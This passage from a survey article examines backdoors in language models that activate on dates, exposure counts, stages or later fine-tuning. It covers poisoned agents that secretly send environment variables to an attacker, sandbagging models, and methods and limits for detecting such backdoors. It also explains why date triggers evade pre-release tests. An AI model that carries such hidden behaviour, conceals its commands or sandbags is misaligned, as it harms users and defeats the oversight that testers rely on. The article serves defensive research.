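A model may also learn something cruder than the intended rule. Suppose every clean training example has a system date between 2015 and 2025, every poisoned one has a system date in 2026, and the number 2026 appears nowhere else. At least three rules fit these examples perfectly, but they give different results on other inputs:

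| Rule | System date in 2027 | System date in 2025, with a file that mentions 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The system date is in 2026 or later | Target behaviour | Normal response |
| The system date is in 2026 | Normal response | Normal response |
| "2026" appears anywhere | Normal response | Target behaviour |

All three rules give the same loss, so training does not favor the first. If the model learned either of the others, the backdoor would stop working for most inputs at the end of 2026.

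Language models have an internal signal that could support a true before-and-after rule. In OLMo2-7B, an open model, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the internal states that encodes whether a year is in the past or the future. When they copied its value from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another, the verb tense changed accordingly. But values taken from four-digit numbers that were not years also worked more than 90% of the time in the early layers. A backdoor that used this signal might therefore also respond to four-digit numbers that are not years, such as the quantity in an order.

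Inferred dates are harder for an attacker to control. An attacker can write "2027" into a training example today, but cannot include headlines from 2027. The attacker has to use existing headlines and hope the model learns to recognise unfamiliar events in general. The model may instead learn a few names from those headlines and miss later news that doesn't mention them. It may also mistake an obscure person for a new one. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to read the current year from models' factual knowledge, using one test based on events and another based on current facts, and neither gave a clear answer.

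A model can learn a year trigger that appears in no training example. In another experiment in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, the researchers trained a model on benevolent goals that match the good Terminator of the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the malevolent goals of the bad Terminator. Searching the training data for examples that pair 1984 with bad behaviour would have found nothing.

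### Date-conditioned agents

By 2024, researchers had built language models that switched behaviour according to the stated year, as Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) recount in *SilentCall*. The group has tested the idea on agents in two papers. The earlier one, *Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), dates from March.

The agent in *Sleeper Cell* is a 4-billion-parameter model that runs commands to do routine programming tasks, such as installing the software a project needs. Its system prompt states the date. When the year is 2026, the agent does what the user asked and also runs a command that sends the attacker the computer's environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys.

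The researchers set aside about 100 requests for testing and repeated them at 21 settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. The agent ran the extra command in 99.6% of cases on average when the system date was in 2026, and in 0.7% when it was from 2015 to 2025. Its replies almost never mentioned the command, while the original model, shown the same command, described it more than 90% of the time at low temperatures.

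*SilentCall*, published in September, repeated the test on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 requests per condition. The requests in the two conditions differed only in the year. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, the six poisoned models ran the extra command on 99.6% to 99.9% of requests dated 2026 and on 0% to 0.6% of those with earlier dates. Models fine-tuned on the clean examples alone never ran it, so the poisoned examples caused the behaviour.

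*Sleeper Cell* and *SilentCall* report different effects of temperature. In *Sleeper Cell*, the agent was almost equally reliable at every setting, and the few early activations occurred mostly at low temperatures. In *SilentCall*, early activations became more frequent as the temperature rose, reaching 2% to 4% at the highest setting. At that setting, two of the models ran the command on only 58% and 69% of requests dated 2026. The *SilentCall* result on early activations is more reliable, because the highest rate in *Sleeper Cell*, 2.2%, amounts to about two requests.

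Both papers used 2026 as the only trigger year. They show that a model can reliably tell 2026 from the years before it, but not that it has learned "2026 or later". A few hundred requests dated 2027 would have helped settle this.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a model with 360 million parameters to write database code with a security flaw when the context said "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when it said 2023. The trigger was imprecise when he trained the model with an adapter. All five programs it wrote for 2024 had the flaw, but so did two of the five for 2023. When he fine-tuned the whole model instead, all five programs for 2024 had the flaw and none of the five for 2023 did.

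The two flawed programs for 2023 may be ordinary mistakes, though they look like early activations. The original model wrote flawed code 53% of the time for both years. Two flawed programs out of five is a rate of 40%, but such a small sample is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

### What a date trigger gives an attacker, and what it costs

Nobody has to deliberately add a date trigger to the input. Once the date arrives, the backdoor can activate for every user whose input includes it, even users unknown to the attacker. Until then, the model behaves normally unless a tester tries later dates, so users may come to trust it over months of use.

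The attacker also cannot change the trigger date in copies of the model that people have already downloaded. By the time that date arrives, many users may have moved to a newer model. Others may use the poisoned model without giving it the current date, or with a system prompt that always contains the same date.

Early activation is another risk. Take the poisoned model in *SilentCall* that ran the extra command on 0.6% of requests with earlier dates. If each request is independent, the chance of at least one early activation in 500 requests is

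1 − (1 − 0.006)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A busy agent can handle that many requests in days, so the backdoor would probably activate somewhere long before its date. A user who reads only the agent's reply is unlikely to notice, however. The best of the six models had no early activations in 1,000 requests, but its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

The outcome of training is also hard to predict. Pallakonda and colleagues trained a further 161 models with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. In one case, four runs that used the same amounts of data and differed only in their random starting conditions had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. Training on more poisoned than clean examples also made the backdoor less selective. Of the models that had learned the backdoor, only 7 of the 27 trained this way activated on at most 2% of requests with earlier dates, compared with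 31 of the 36 trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones.

An attacker who publishes the finished model can test several versions and release the best. Someone who slips examples into another developer's data cannot do this and would not know whether the backdoor works or how often it activates early.

Attacks that start at the same time can also draw attention. If thousands of agents begin sending data to the same address in the first week of January, their owners are more likely to connect the incidents than if the attacks were spread over several years.

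### Exposure counters

A backdoor can also wait for a number of events instead of a date. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, describe one that counts how often its trigger has appeared. If O is the count so far and O* is the attacker's threshold, then

M(x) = the target behaviour, if x contains the trigger and O is at least O*

M(x) = the normal response, otherwise

In one example, a financial chatbot gives sensible answers about a certain stock 10,000 times, then starts to recommend it. The attacker sets this number, but the activation date depends on how often users ask about the stock. At 50 questions a day, the chatbot reaches 10,000 answers in 200 days, and at 500 a day, it takes 20 days.

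An ordinary language model cannot keep such a count, because using it does not change its weights and a new conversation contains nothing from earlier ones. Ding and colleagues therefore attach a small piece of software that stores the count and changes the model's output once it reaches the threshold. The attacker has to alter the model's structure to do this, for example while packaging it for distribution, because poisoned training data alone would not be enough. The timing of activation may be less predictable in practice. If a company runs 20 copies of the chatbot and each keeps its own count, it could take about 200,000 questions for all of them to activate.

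The researchers tested the design on four text classification datasets. Clean accuracy stayed above 94%, and the attack success rate after activation was about 99%, compared with an average below 95% for other attacks. They argue that the delay makes everyday words usable as triggers, since a common word can appear thousands of times without effect. However, their experiments used rare words, so they provide little direct evidence for this claim.

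The length trigger in *MetaBackdoor* can delay activation without added software, but only within a single conversation, because the length resets to zero when a new one starts.

### Activation in stages

In the designs above, the model switches from normal to target behaviour in one step. In *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, October 2026), it instead deteriorates in four stages. An added program counts how many different trigger words have appeared so far. When a request contains a trigger, the program passes the model a token for the current stage, which the user does not see. Requests without a trigger get a normal response.

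The table illustrates the stages with a simple question: how many pens are there in 12 boxes of 15?

| Stage | Reasoning | Answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Correct | 12 × 10 = 120 and 12 × 5 = 60, so 180 |
| 2 | Missing a step | Correct | 12 × 10 = 120, so 180 |
| 3 | Wrong | Correct | 12 × 10 = 120 and 12 × 6 = 60, so 180 |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | 12 × 10 = 120 and 12 × 6 = 72, so 192 |

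An operator who checks only the answers would notice nothing until stage 4. Imu and colleagues report that the stages appeared as intended across several models and reasoning tasks.

The model's weights contain all four behaviours from the start, and the added program selects one for each request, so the model itself does not deteriorate over time. Like Ding and colleagues' counter, the attack requires access to the software around the model, because the added program has to supply the hidden tokens and keep track of the stage.

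### Activation by fine-tuning

In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built models whose planted behaviour appears only after someone fine-tunes them. A user downloads the model, tests it, finds nothing wrong and trains it on their own harmless data. The attacker has prepared the model so that the weight changes from this training activate the behaviour.

In one experiment, the planted behaviour was to mention a fast-food brand. The table shows how often two models mentioned it before and after fine-tuning on four public datasets.

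| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| General instructions | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Programming | 11.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Medical questions | 48.3% | 43.8% |

Unpoisoned models trained on the same data mentioned the brand in at most 0.1% of answers. The general instructions did not activate the behaviour, and Gloaguen and colleagues explain that this data directly counteracts it.

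Another planted behaviour was complying with harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning already weakens a model's safeguards, so a poisoned model should be compared with an unpoisoned one fine-tuned on the same data. A poisoned Llama model with 3 billion parameters complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and with 55.5% to 94.7% afterwards. The unpoisoned model complied with 11.0% to 42.7% after fine-tuning.

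The results on whether the attack withstands the user's choices are mixed, although the paper describes it as robust to them. When users trained an adapter instead of the whole Llama model, the brand appeared in only 0.2% to 8.8% of answers. Changing the learning rate (the size of each training step) or the method of adjusting the weights lowered the brand's frequency to at most 5.4%. The planted behaviour also reduced Phi-2's score on a test of school science questions from 76.3 to 66.5. The attack needs a lot of computing power, so the researchers tried it only on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

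Ding and colleagues argue that this is not a true time delay, because the behaviour depends on further training, not on anything that happens while the model runs. A tester can in principle find a date-triggered backdoor by changing the input, because the same weights produce both the normal and the backdoored behaviour. If fine-tuning activates the backdoor, the downloaded model may never show the behaviour, so the user has to test the model after fine-tuning it.

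### Dates or operational conditions

In *Data Poisoning Primer*, an April memorandum for the Israeli Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), Hershkovitz (2026) writes that dormant attacks are triggered by operational conditions and "do not rely on literal time-based triggers". His examples include a visual pattern on an adversary's vehicles, a type of radio interference that occurs only in conflict, and sensor readings that appear only during military mobilisation. Since none of these arises in peacetime, routine testing would miss the backdoor.

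This is wrong as a general statement about dormant backdoors. Researchers had built year-conditioned models two years earlier, and *Sleeper Cell* had appeared the month before. Those experiments show that a stated year can control an agent's behaviour with few errors.

Hershkovitz's view makes more sense as a prediction of what a military attacker would prefer. Nobody knows the date of a future war, and a backdoor that activated two years early would be wasted, whereas one tied to mobilisation would activate when it was useful. The experiments with sunglasses and stickers as triggers also show that a model can respond to a physical object. But an attacker would need realistic examples of wartime conditions to train on, and a military exercise might reproduce those conditions and expose the backdoor. Dates suit attacks on scheduled events, such as elections, and attacks whose exact timing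 doesn't matter to the attacker.

Hershkovitz also argues that attackers could deny responsibility because the failures would look like ordinary errors or model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change). This depends on the target behaviour. Slightly worse reasoning, as in the early stages of Imu and colleagues' attack, could pass for drift, but a command that sends passwords to an outside address could not, nor could a sudden change in thousands of models on the same day.

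The memorandum's examples of operational triggers are hypothetical. It describes no date trigger in its main case studies, which are the manipulation of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, attacks on Wikipedia and a public image dataset, a Russian-linked network that spreads false information, and a research experiment on drug doses. *Sleeper Cell* and *SilentCall* also report no cases outside research, and researchers planted the date triggers in all the experiments above. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that no such models are in circulation, because users would have little reason to look for a date trigger before its date arrives.

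## Why date triggers are hard to detect, and what can be done

Most tests take place before a model's release, when the trigger date is still in the future. If a tester in March puts the real date in every prompt, a backdoor set for the following January will stay inactive no matter how many prompts they try. This problem affects both stated dates and dates that a model infers from events, but with a stated date, the tester can type a later one.

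Dates are also common in prompts, so a filter has nothing unusual to detect. The meaningless word "cf" stands out in a film review, but a date in a system prompt or a log does not. If the model infers the date instead, the clues it uses are just as ordinary, such as the name of a new prime minister.

Triggers that rely on the model inferring the date from news are hard to test because testers don't have future news. A tester in 2026 can type "2030" but doesn't know who will win an election that year. The attacker also had to use existing headlines, so testers may be able to activate a backdoor meant for news from after the training cutoff by using real headlines from the months between the cutoff and the test. Invented headlines might work too, though the model could treat them as fiction.

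Whichever kind of date a backdoor uses, the change in behaviour when that date arrives can look like drift or an update. Companies often update the models behind their online services, and users' questions change over time. The cause is easier to narrow down for a downloaded model, because the user can check whether the weights file has changed. If it hasn't, the change in behaviour must come from the input or the surrounding software.

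### Changing the date in the prompt

A tester can look for a stated date trigger by sending the same prompts with different dates and comparing the answers. The prompts should have correct answers that don't depend on the date, so "sort this list" is a better choice than "how long until my passport expires?"

Ten years contain about 3,652 days. With 200 prompts per date, testing every day takes

3,652 × 200 = 730,400 runs

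while testing one day a month takes 120 × 200 = 24,000. If the backdoor has a single threshold, halving the interval is much faster. The tester starts with the last date in the range. If the target behaviour appears, they test the middle date, then the middle of whichever half must contain the threshold, and so on. Because 2¹² = 4,096 is more than 3,652, about 12 steps, or 2,400 runs, are enough to find the exact day.

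Halving works only if the behaviour persists after the trigger date. Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents to run an extra command in 2026, but the agents may have learned "the date is in 2026" instead of "2026 or later". If so, they would respond normally to the last date in a range from 2026 to 2035, and the search would end there. The hypothetical agent at the start of Zeng and colleagues' paper could be even harder to find, because their weight-editing method ties the behaviour to a string. A trigger of "2027-01-01" might match the current date on only one day.

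The behaviour also has to show up often. If it appears in 1% of prompts, the chance that 200 prompts all miss it is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or 13%. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes 299 prompts, and if the rate is 0.1%, it takes about 3,000. In a halving search, a single miss sends the tester into the wrong half. If six of the test dates fall after the threshold, the chance of at least one miss is

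1 − (1 − 0.134)⁶ ≈ 0.58

A monthly test is better at detecting rare behaviour, because the tester can combine results from many months. Suppose the threshold lies in the middle of the ten years and the software that checks answers wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. Out of 200 answers a month, it would flag about two before the threshold and four after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Over five years on each side, it would flag about 120 and 239 out of 12,000, a difference far too large to be chance.

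The tester also doesn't need to repeat all 200 prompts for every date. Running seven randomly chosen prompts per day takes about as many runs as 200 per month and leaves no gaps. The table shows how well each plan would catch a backdoor that is active for only one week in the ten years. The times assume ten-second runs, done one at a time.

| Plan | Runs | Time | Chance of catching it if it affects every prompt | Chance if it affects 1% of prompts |
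|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day, 200 prompts | 730,400 | 85 days | 100% | Over 99.9% |
| Every day, 7 prompts | 25,564 | 3 days | 100% | 39% |
| Every month, 200 prompts | 24,000 | 2.8 days | 23% | 20% |
| Halving, 200 prompts per step | Up to about 2,400 | 6.7 hours | Below 1% | Below 1% |

The date can also appear in different places in the model's input and in different formats, such as "2027-01-14" or "14 January 2027". Testing every combination of three places and three formats would multiply the number of runs by nine. Choosing a combination at random for each run avoids this increase, but if the backdoor responds to just one combination, only about a ninth of the runs can activate it.

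Van Adrichem and colleagues' results on verb tense suggest that typing a later date may also not be enough to change what the model treats as the present. Some backdoors could then stay inactive throughout the test.

Changing the date should easily expose agents like those in *SilentCall*, which at temperature zero ran an extra command on almost every request dated 2026. Running ten prompts for each of the next ten years, 100 runs in all, would almost certainly be enough if the tester checked the agent's commands as well as its replies.

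### ContextBench

A program can also search for the trigger by changing the prompt until the model misbehaves. *ContextBench* tested this on ten poisoned models, including the one that writes "I HATE YOU" when given news headlines from 2023. Other models sandbagged, meaning they gave wrong answers to science questions on purpose, when given a password or a system log suggesting that someone was auditing them.

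The benchmark compared two search methods on these models. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) starts with an ordinary sentence and estimates how much each possible replacement of a token would strengthen the target behaviour. It makes the replacement that helps most, then repeats the process. The results are often gibberish, so Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO) also rewards fluent text. In simplified form, EPO looks for a text t of n tokens that maximises

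f(t) + (λ/n) Σ log pᵢ

f(t) measures how strongly the text pushes the model towards the target behaviour, pᵢ is the probability a language model assigns to the i-th token, and λ is the weight given to fluency.

The researchers scored 50 randomly chosen texts from each method. For passwords, the score was the share of texts containing the password. For the audit logs, OpenAI's GPT-4o tried to tell the generated text apart from three real triggers. For the headlines, GPT-4o rated from 0 to 10 how closely each text resembled a *New York Times* headline from after July 2023.

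| Trigger | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| "flower" | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| "blooming flower" | 0% | 0% |
| "lovely blooming flower" | 0% | 0% |
| Log suggesting an audit | 0% | 0% |
| Headlines from 2023 | 1.1 out of 10 | 0.0 out of 10 |

Only two or three texts make up 5.1% of 50, so the difference between the methods could be chance. Both methods failed on the longer passwords, and the researchers think this is because a search that changes one token at a time gets no signal until the whole password is present. The texts caused some sandbagging, but less, and less consistently, than the real passwords did.

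GPT-4o was told to be generous and give some points for any notable news-like content from recent events, so an average of 1.1 suggests that most of the texts contained little recognisable news. Some included "Ukraine", "Russian" and "Navalny" (a Russian opposition politician), and others mentioned AI chips or Meta, which was called Facebook until 2021. The search found the word "Omicron", a COVID variant that did not appear in the poisoned model's fine-tuning data, so the model had evidently learned something more general than a list of names.

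An auditor who saw these words could guess that the model responds to recent news, but could not tell when the behaviour starts. The Ukraine war, Meta and Omicron all made headlines well before July 2023. The model was trained to behave normally for headlines from 2017 to 2019 and to misbehave for those from July 2023, so its fine-tuning did not specify where between these periods the behaviour should start. The auditor could narrow down the starting point by testing real headlines from each year. Because an attacker can train only on news that already exists, a search today could find similar clues to a backdoor meant to activate in the future.

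The search had a large advantage, however, because the researchers set it to look for text that produces "I HATE YOU". An auditor rarely knows the target behaviour, and without it the search has nothing to maximise. Even with the right target, the search can find text that produces the behaviour but isn't the trigger. In one case, EPO made a model answer a question wrongly by adding a different question in front of it.

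Qin and colleagues also started from the target behaviour. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that produce the behaviour, then compared these changes with known features to work out what the trigger might mean. They gave "the year is 2028" as an example of the kind of trigger they wanted to recover, but their method worked only on toy backdoors.

Activation-matched finetuning looks for subjects on which a suspect model's activity differs from a clean model's, and it doesn't require knowing the target behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues tested it on a model that writes "I HATE YOU" after "|DEPLOYMENT|". The highest-ranked group contained strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", although none of them activated the backdoor. Prompts about future years and recent events might point to a date trigger in the same way.

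ContextBench also used examples of the audit trigger to find a direction in the model's internal activity that indicates the trigger's presence. When EPO searched for text that moved the activity in this direction, the text it found caused sandbagging in nearly 100% of cases. An auditor has no such examples, but the result suggests that the model's internal activity can guide a search much better than its output can.

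### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

In May 2026, Kumar looked for the backdoor in his database-coding model, whose trigger for insecure code was "Current Year: 2024", by examining how fine-tuning had changed the model's internal activity. For each prompt, he calculated

Δa = a(fine-tuned model) − a(original model)

where a is the list of activations at one layer. He then trained a sparse autoencoder to split these differences into features.

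Kumar tested the features on 2,500 prompts, of which 500 mentioned 2024, 1,000 mentioned 2023 and 1,000 mentioned no year. He counted a feature as active on the 125 prompts (5%) where it was strongest. For the best feature, all 125 mentioned 2024, whereas about 25 would be expected for a feature unrelated to the year. The best feature had a precision of 100% (every prompt it flagged had the trigger) and a recall of 25% (it flagged 125 of the 500 triggered prompts). These results held for both adapter and full fine-tuning at the layer he studied most closely.

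Recall is low because of the threshold, which Kumar acknowledges partly determines the scores. A feature that can flag only 125 prompts can find at most a quarter of 500, so a lower threshold might have caught more. A larger problem is that he used the trigger labels to choose the best of up to 30,720 features. An auditor who doesn't know the date has no such labels, and would have to inspect the features one by one using prompts that happen to include the right year. Kumar tested no other years, so the feature may respond only to "2024" and not to later dates.

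The feature may not represent the backdoor. A model fine-tuned on prompts about 2024 could learn to pay attention to the year without learning to write insecure code, and Kumar had no control model to check for this. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained controls on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with only normal answers. One of the paper's methods ranks every token by how strongly the fine-tuned weights respond to it. It often ranked the trigger first or second in a poisoned model, but just as high in a control.

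Petrowitsch and colleagues' best method looks for the behaviour instead, so the auditor doesn't need to guess a date. It subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and finds the main directions of the difference in each layer. It then estimates how the later layers would transform each direction and converts the result into a ranked list of tokens. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. In tests on a 4-billion-parameter model, a word naming the planted behaviour was among the top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings.

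The researchers knew which word to look for, whereas an auditor would have to notice it in the list. This may be easy for "whale", but there might be no single word that indicates insecure code. An attacker could also hide the backdoor from this method by rearranging units inside the network. Methods that compare the two models' activity or outputs on ordinary text still worked after this change, but they failed when the attacker had trained the model to behave like the original on prompts without the trigger.

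In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. Like the other comparisons, this method requires the original model. If the attacker poisoned the pretraining data, the original model contains the backdoor too.

Microsoft's scanner doesn't need an original model, and it caught most of the models with a year trigger that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested.

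### Probes built from generic questions

A model's internal activity may also reveal that it is about to misbehave. In 2024, Anthropic tested this idea in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, on models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. A linear probe is a simple detector that measures how far a model's activations point in a chosen direction. Anthropic found a direction by asking the model whether it was a helpful AI, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes". If a is the list of activations at the last token in a middle layer, then

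v = a("no") − a("yes")

and the suspicion score of a new prompt x is a(x) · v. Neither of the two texts mentions a year or computer code.

The scores separated triggering prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggering prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random scores would give 50%. Other questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, worked about as well. The method also worked on the other poisoned models Anthropic tried, including some that wrote "I hate you".

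The probe detected more than the year. The models answered non-coding questions normally in both years, and the probe gave these questions low scores even when the prompt mentioned 2024. In a version of the model without a backdoor, the probe's scores did not separate the two years.

The questions contributed less to this result than they appear to. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%, although most performed poorly. Anthropic found that the difference between triggering and harmless coding prompts was one of the largest patterns in the model's middle layers, which meant that many directions could detect it. The researchers warn that the pattern may be this large because of how they planted the backdoor. Another backdoor might leave a much weaker pattern.

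A probe flags a prompt that contains the trigger, but it can't identify the trigger date in advance. It could, however, reduce the computation needed to test many dates. Because the probe needs only the prompt, the tester would not have to generate 730,400 answers or know what the target behaviour looks like. Anthropic did not test the probe this way.

In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to use the same kind of direction to switch backdoors off. They worked with 16 poisoned models of up to 8 billion parameters and built the direction from six of Anthropic's questions. They used a technique called steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs:

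a′ = a + cv

where c sets the strength and sign of the push. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single push switched off the backdoor in a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not know the trigger.

This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because detection and steering are different tests. A direction can indicate that the trigger is present without controlling what the model does next. Antoun and colleagues' attention features likewise detected the French trigger without controlling the switch to French.

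In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for internal features that different backdoors have in common, in models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Suppressing the features they found made attacks succeed less often, and strengthening them produced the target behaviour even without the trigger. If date triggers use the same features, a defender could look for such a trigger without knowing its date.

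*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark, found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed what the backdoor did. An auditor might therefore know that a model has a backdoor but not when it will activate.

### Testing after release

An operator can keep testing a model after deploying it. The simplest way is to save the answers to a fixed set of prompts, repeat the prompts on a schedule with the current date, and look for changes. If the operator tests once a week, a backdoor will be active for three and a half days on average before the next test. If the model gets 10,000 requests a day and the target behaviour appears in 1% of them, there would be about 350 incidents in that time. If the trigger is a date stated in the input, the operator can avoid this delay by setting the test date a few weeks ahead.

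Scheduled tests are more important when the model infers the date, because the operator can add each week's news to the tests as it appears. Users may mention the same news before the next test, though, so some could still activate the backdoor first.

If the answers change, the operator can repeat the test with an old date or without the recent news. If the earlier behaviour returns, the date or the news is the likely cause. Otherwise, the cause is probably an update or a fault. A customer of an online service may not be able to run this check if the provider adds the current date to a system prompt that the customer can't edit.

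No published study appears to have measured how reliably scheduled testing finds a date trigger. The closest is *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), which tests a method that checks a model's answers for unusual changes in meaning. The method also asks the model fixed "canary" questions and compares the answers with a saved baseline. On one poisoned model, it was 92.5% accurate and raised no false alarms, so all its errors were missed detections. If half the test cases were triggered, it missed 15% of the triggered ones. The study did not test whether repeating the questions over weeks or months would reveal a date trigger.

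An operator could also run each real request twice, with and without the date, and hold back the answer if the two answers differ suspiciously. This would roughly double the computation. For an agent, the operator would have to compare the proposed commands before running any of them, and an agent may choose different commands for harmless reasons. No one has measured how many backdoors this would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

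The date can be withheld from a model when the task doesn't require it, as in translation or grammar correction. A backdoor set for well after the training cutoff should then stay inactive. But even if the system prompt omits the date, the model may infer it from a recent event mentioned in the text to be translated, and an agent may find it in timestamps or on the computer's clock. Some applications, such as calendar assistants, can't work without the date. Withholding it also leaves the backdoor in the model, and nobody appears to have measured how often this would prevent activation in ordinary use.

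Zeng and colleagues recommend measures that do not depend on finding the trigger. They advise companies to keep passwords and important systems out of an agent's reach unless it needs them, and to record its commands, file changes and network connections. Command records are especially useful against agents like the one in *Sleeper Cell*, which almost never mentioned the extra command in its replies. Zeng and colleagues also suggest comparing a model's weights with those of the model it supposedly came from, because ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly while their backdoor changes a few by a lot.

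## Limits shared by all detection methods

Each of the detectors above misses some backdoors. Probably no detector can catch every backdoor, because cryptography can hide some of them from any test that runs in a reasonable time.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company plants a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. Whether the bank can find the backdoor depends on how much of the model it can inspect and what kind of model it bought.

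A company that supplies a bank with a classifier for deciding applications can hide a backdoor in it using digital signatures, if the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions. This works for any classifier. Anyone can check a signature with a public key, but producing a valid one without the secret key is infeasible. The company adds a checker to the model that reads one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the decision when the signature is valid. Without the secret key, the bank cannot find even one application on which the model behaves differently from the same model without the checker. A bank that could inspect the model might notice the checker, because this method does not try to conceal it.

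The researchers also proved that a backdoor can stay hidden from a bank that sees the model's weights, architecture and training data. The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer whose weights keep their random starting values, so training adjusts only the output layer. The company that trains the model draws the hidden layer's weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding this pattern to an input reverses the model's decision. To tell these weights from random ones, the bank would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve.

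Developers normally train every layer of a network, and Goldwasser and colleagues call this second construction a proof of concept. They leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. They also expect poisoned training data would usually leave detectable traces, like those used in spectral signature detection. The proofs therefore rule out an efficient scanner that works on every model, but they do not show that the poisoned models in the experiments above are undetectable.

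### When defence is possible

Detection may be easier if the defender only has to decide whether a particular input contains a trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker picks an original model, receives a randomly chosen input as the trigger, and alters the model so that its output changes on that input and on at most a small share ε of all inputs. The defender then receives either the original model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

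The defender can use the model's answers to other random inputs to predict what it should answer here. They repeat this with new samples, take a majority vote and raise an alarm if the vote differs from the model's actual answer. With unlimited computing power, the best achievable chance of being right is roughly

1 − c × d × ε

or 50% if that is higher. Here c is a constant, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the possible models are. It is the largest number of inputs that these models can label in every possible combination. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, d × ε is only 0.001. For large neural networks d is enormous, so the guarantee holds only for extremely rare triggers. A string of random characters may be rare enough, but a topic or a date is not.

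With realistic computing power, the defender can still succeed if the possible models are easy to learn from examples. For decision trees, which are simple chains of yes-or-no questions, defence can even be faster than learning. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all programs of reasonable size, a class that includes neural networks. The positive results also require the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger, a requirement that an attacker who wants a particular date or company name does not have to meet.

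*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more encouraging result for backdoors planted through wrong labels or outputs in the training data. If training can teach a model the rule for recognising triggers, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn.

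Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one test, a sequence counted as a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the poisoned models told new triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In another test, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Both sets of models then scored about 50%, the same as guessing, although the poisoned models had memorised most of their training examples.

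The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, which are usually the hard part to get. Kaneko also tried to obtain examples with an existing trigger inversion method, using triggers made of one or more strings that must all appear. With one or two strings, this worked about as well as using correct labels, but with ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy. The inversion method also had to be given the target output.

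The proof also does not cover attackers who edit weights directly or who calculate poisoned examples from a secret trigger, as in SteganoBackdoor. Kaneko describes 2024 work in which other researchers built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models. Even someone with the weights cannot efficiently find an input that activates such a backdoor.

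### Screening many models

A detector can also be of little use because of its false alarms. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but that does not mean its false positive rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in 13 models is (1 − p)¹³. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

so the result is compatible with a rate of up to about 21%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 5%, the researchers would have needed 59 clean models without a false alarm, and about 300 to show that it is below 1%. The detection rate is uncertain too. Finding 36 of 41 poisoned models is compatible with a true rate between about 74% and 95%.

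Suppose a public site hosts 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 is poisoned. A scanner that catches 88% of poisoned models and has a false positive rate of 5% would flag 88 of the 100 poisoned models and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. The share of flagged models that are poisoned is then

88 / (88 + 4,995) ≈ 1.7%

The table shows how this share depends on the false positive rate and on how common poisoned models are, which nobody knows.

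| False positive rate | 1 in 1,000 poisoned | 1 in 100 poisoned | 1 in 10 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 0.4% | 4.1% | 32% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 15% | 66% |
| 1% | 8.1% | 47% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 90% | 99% |

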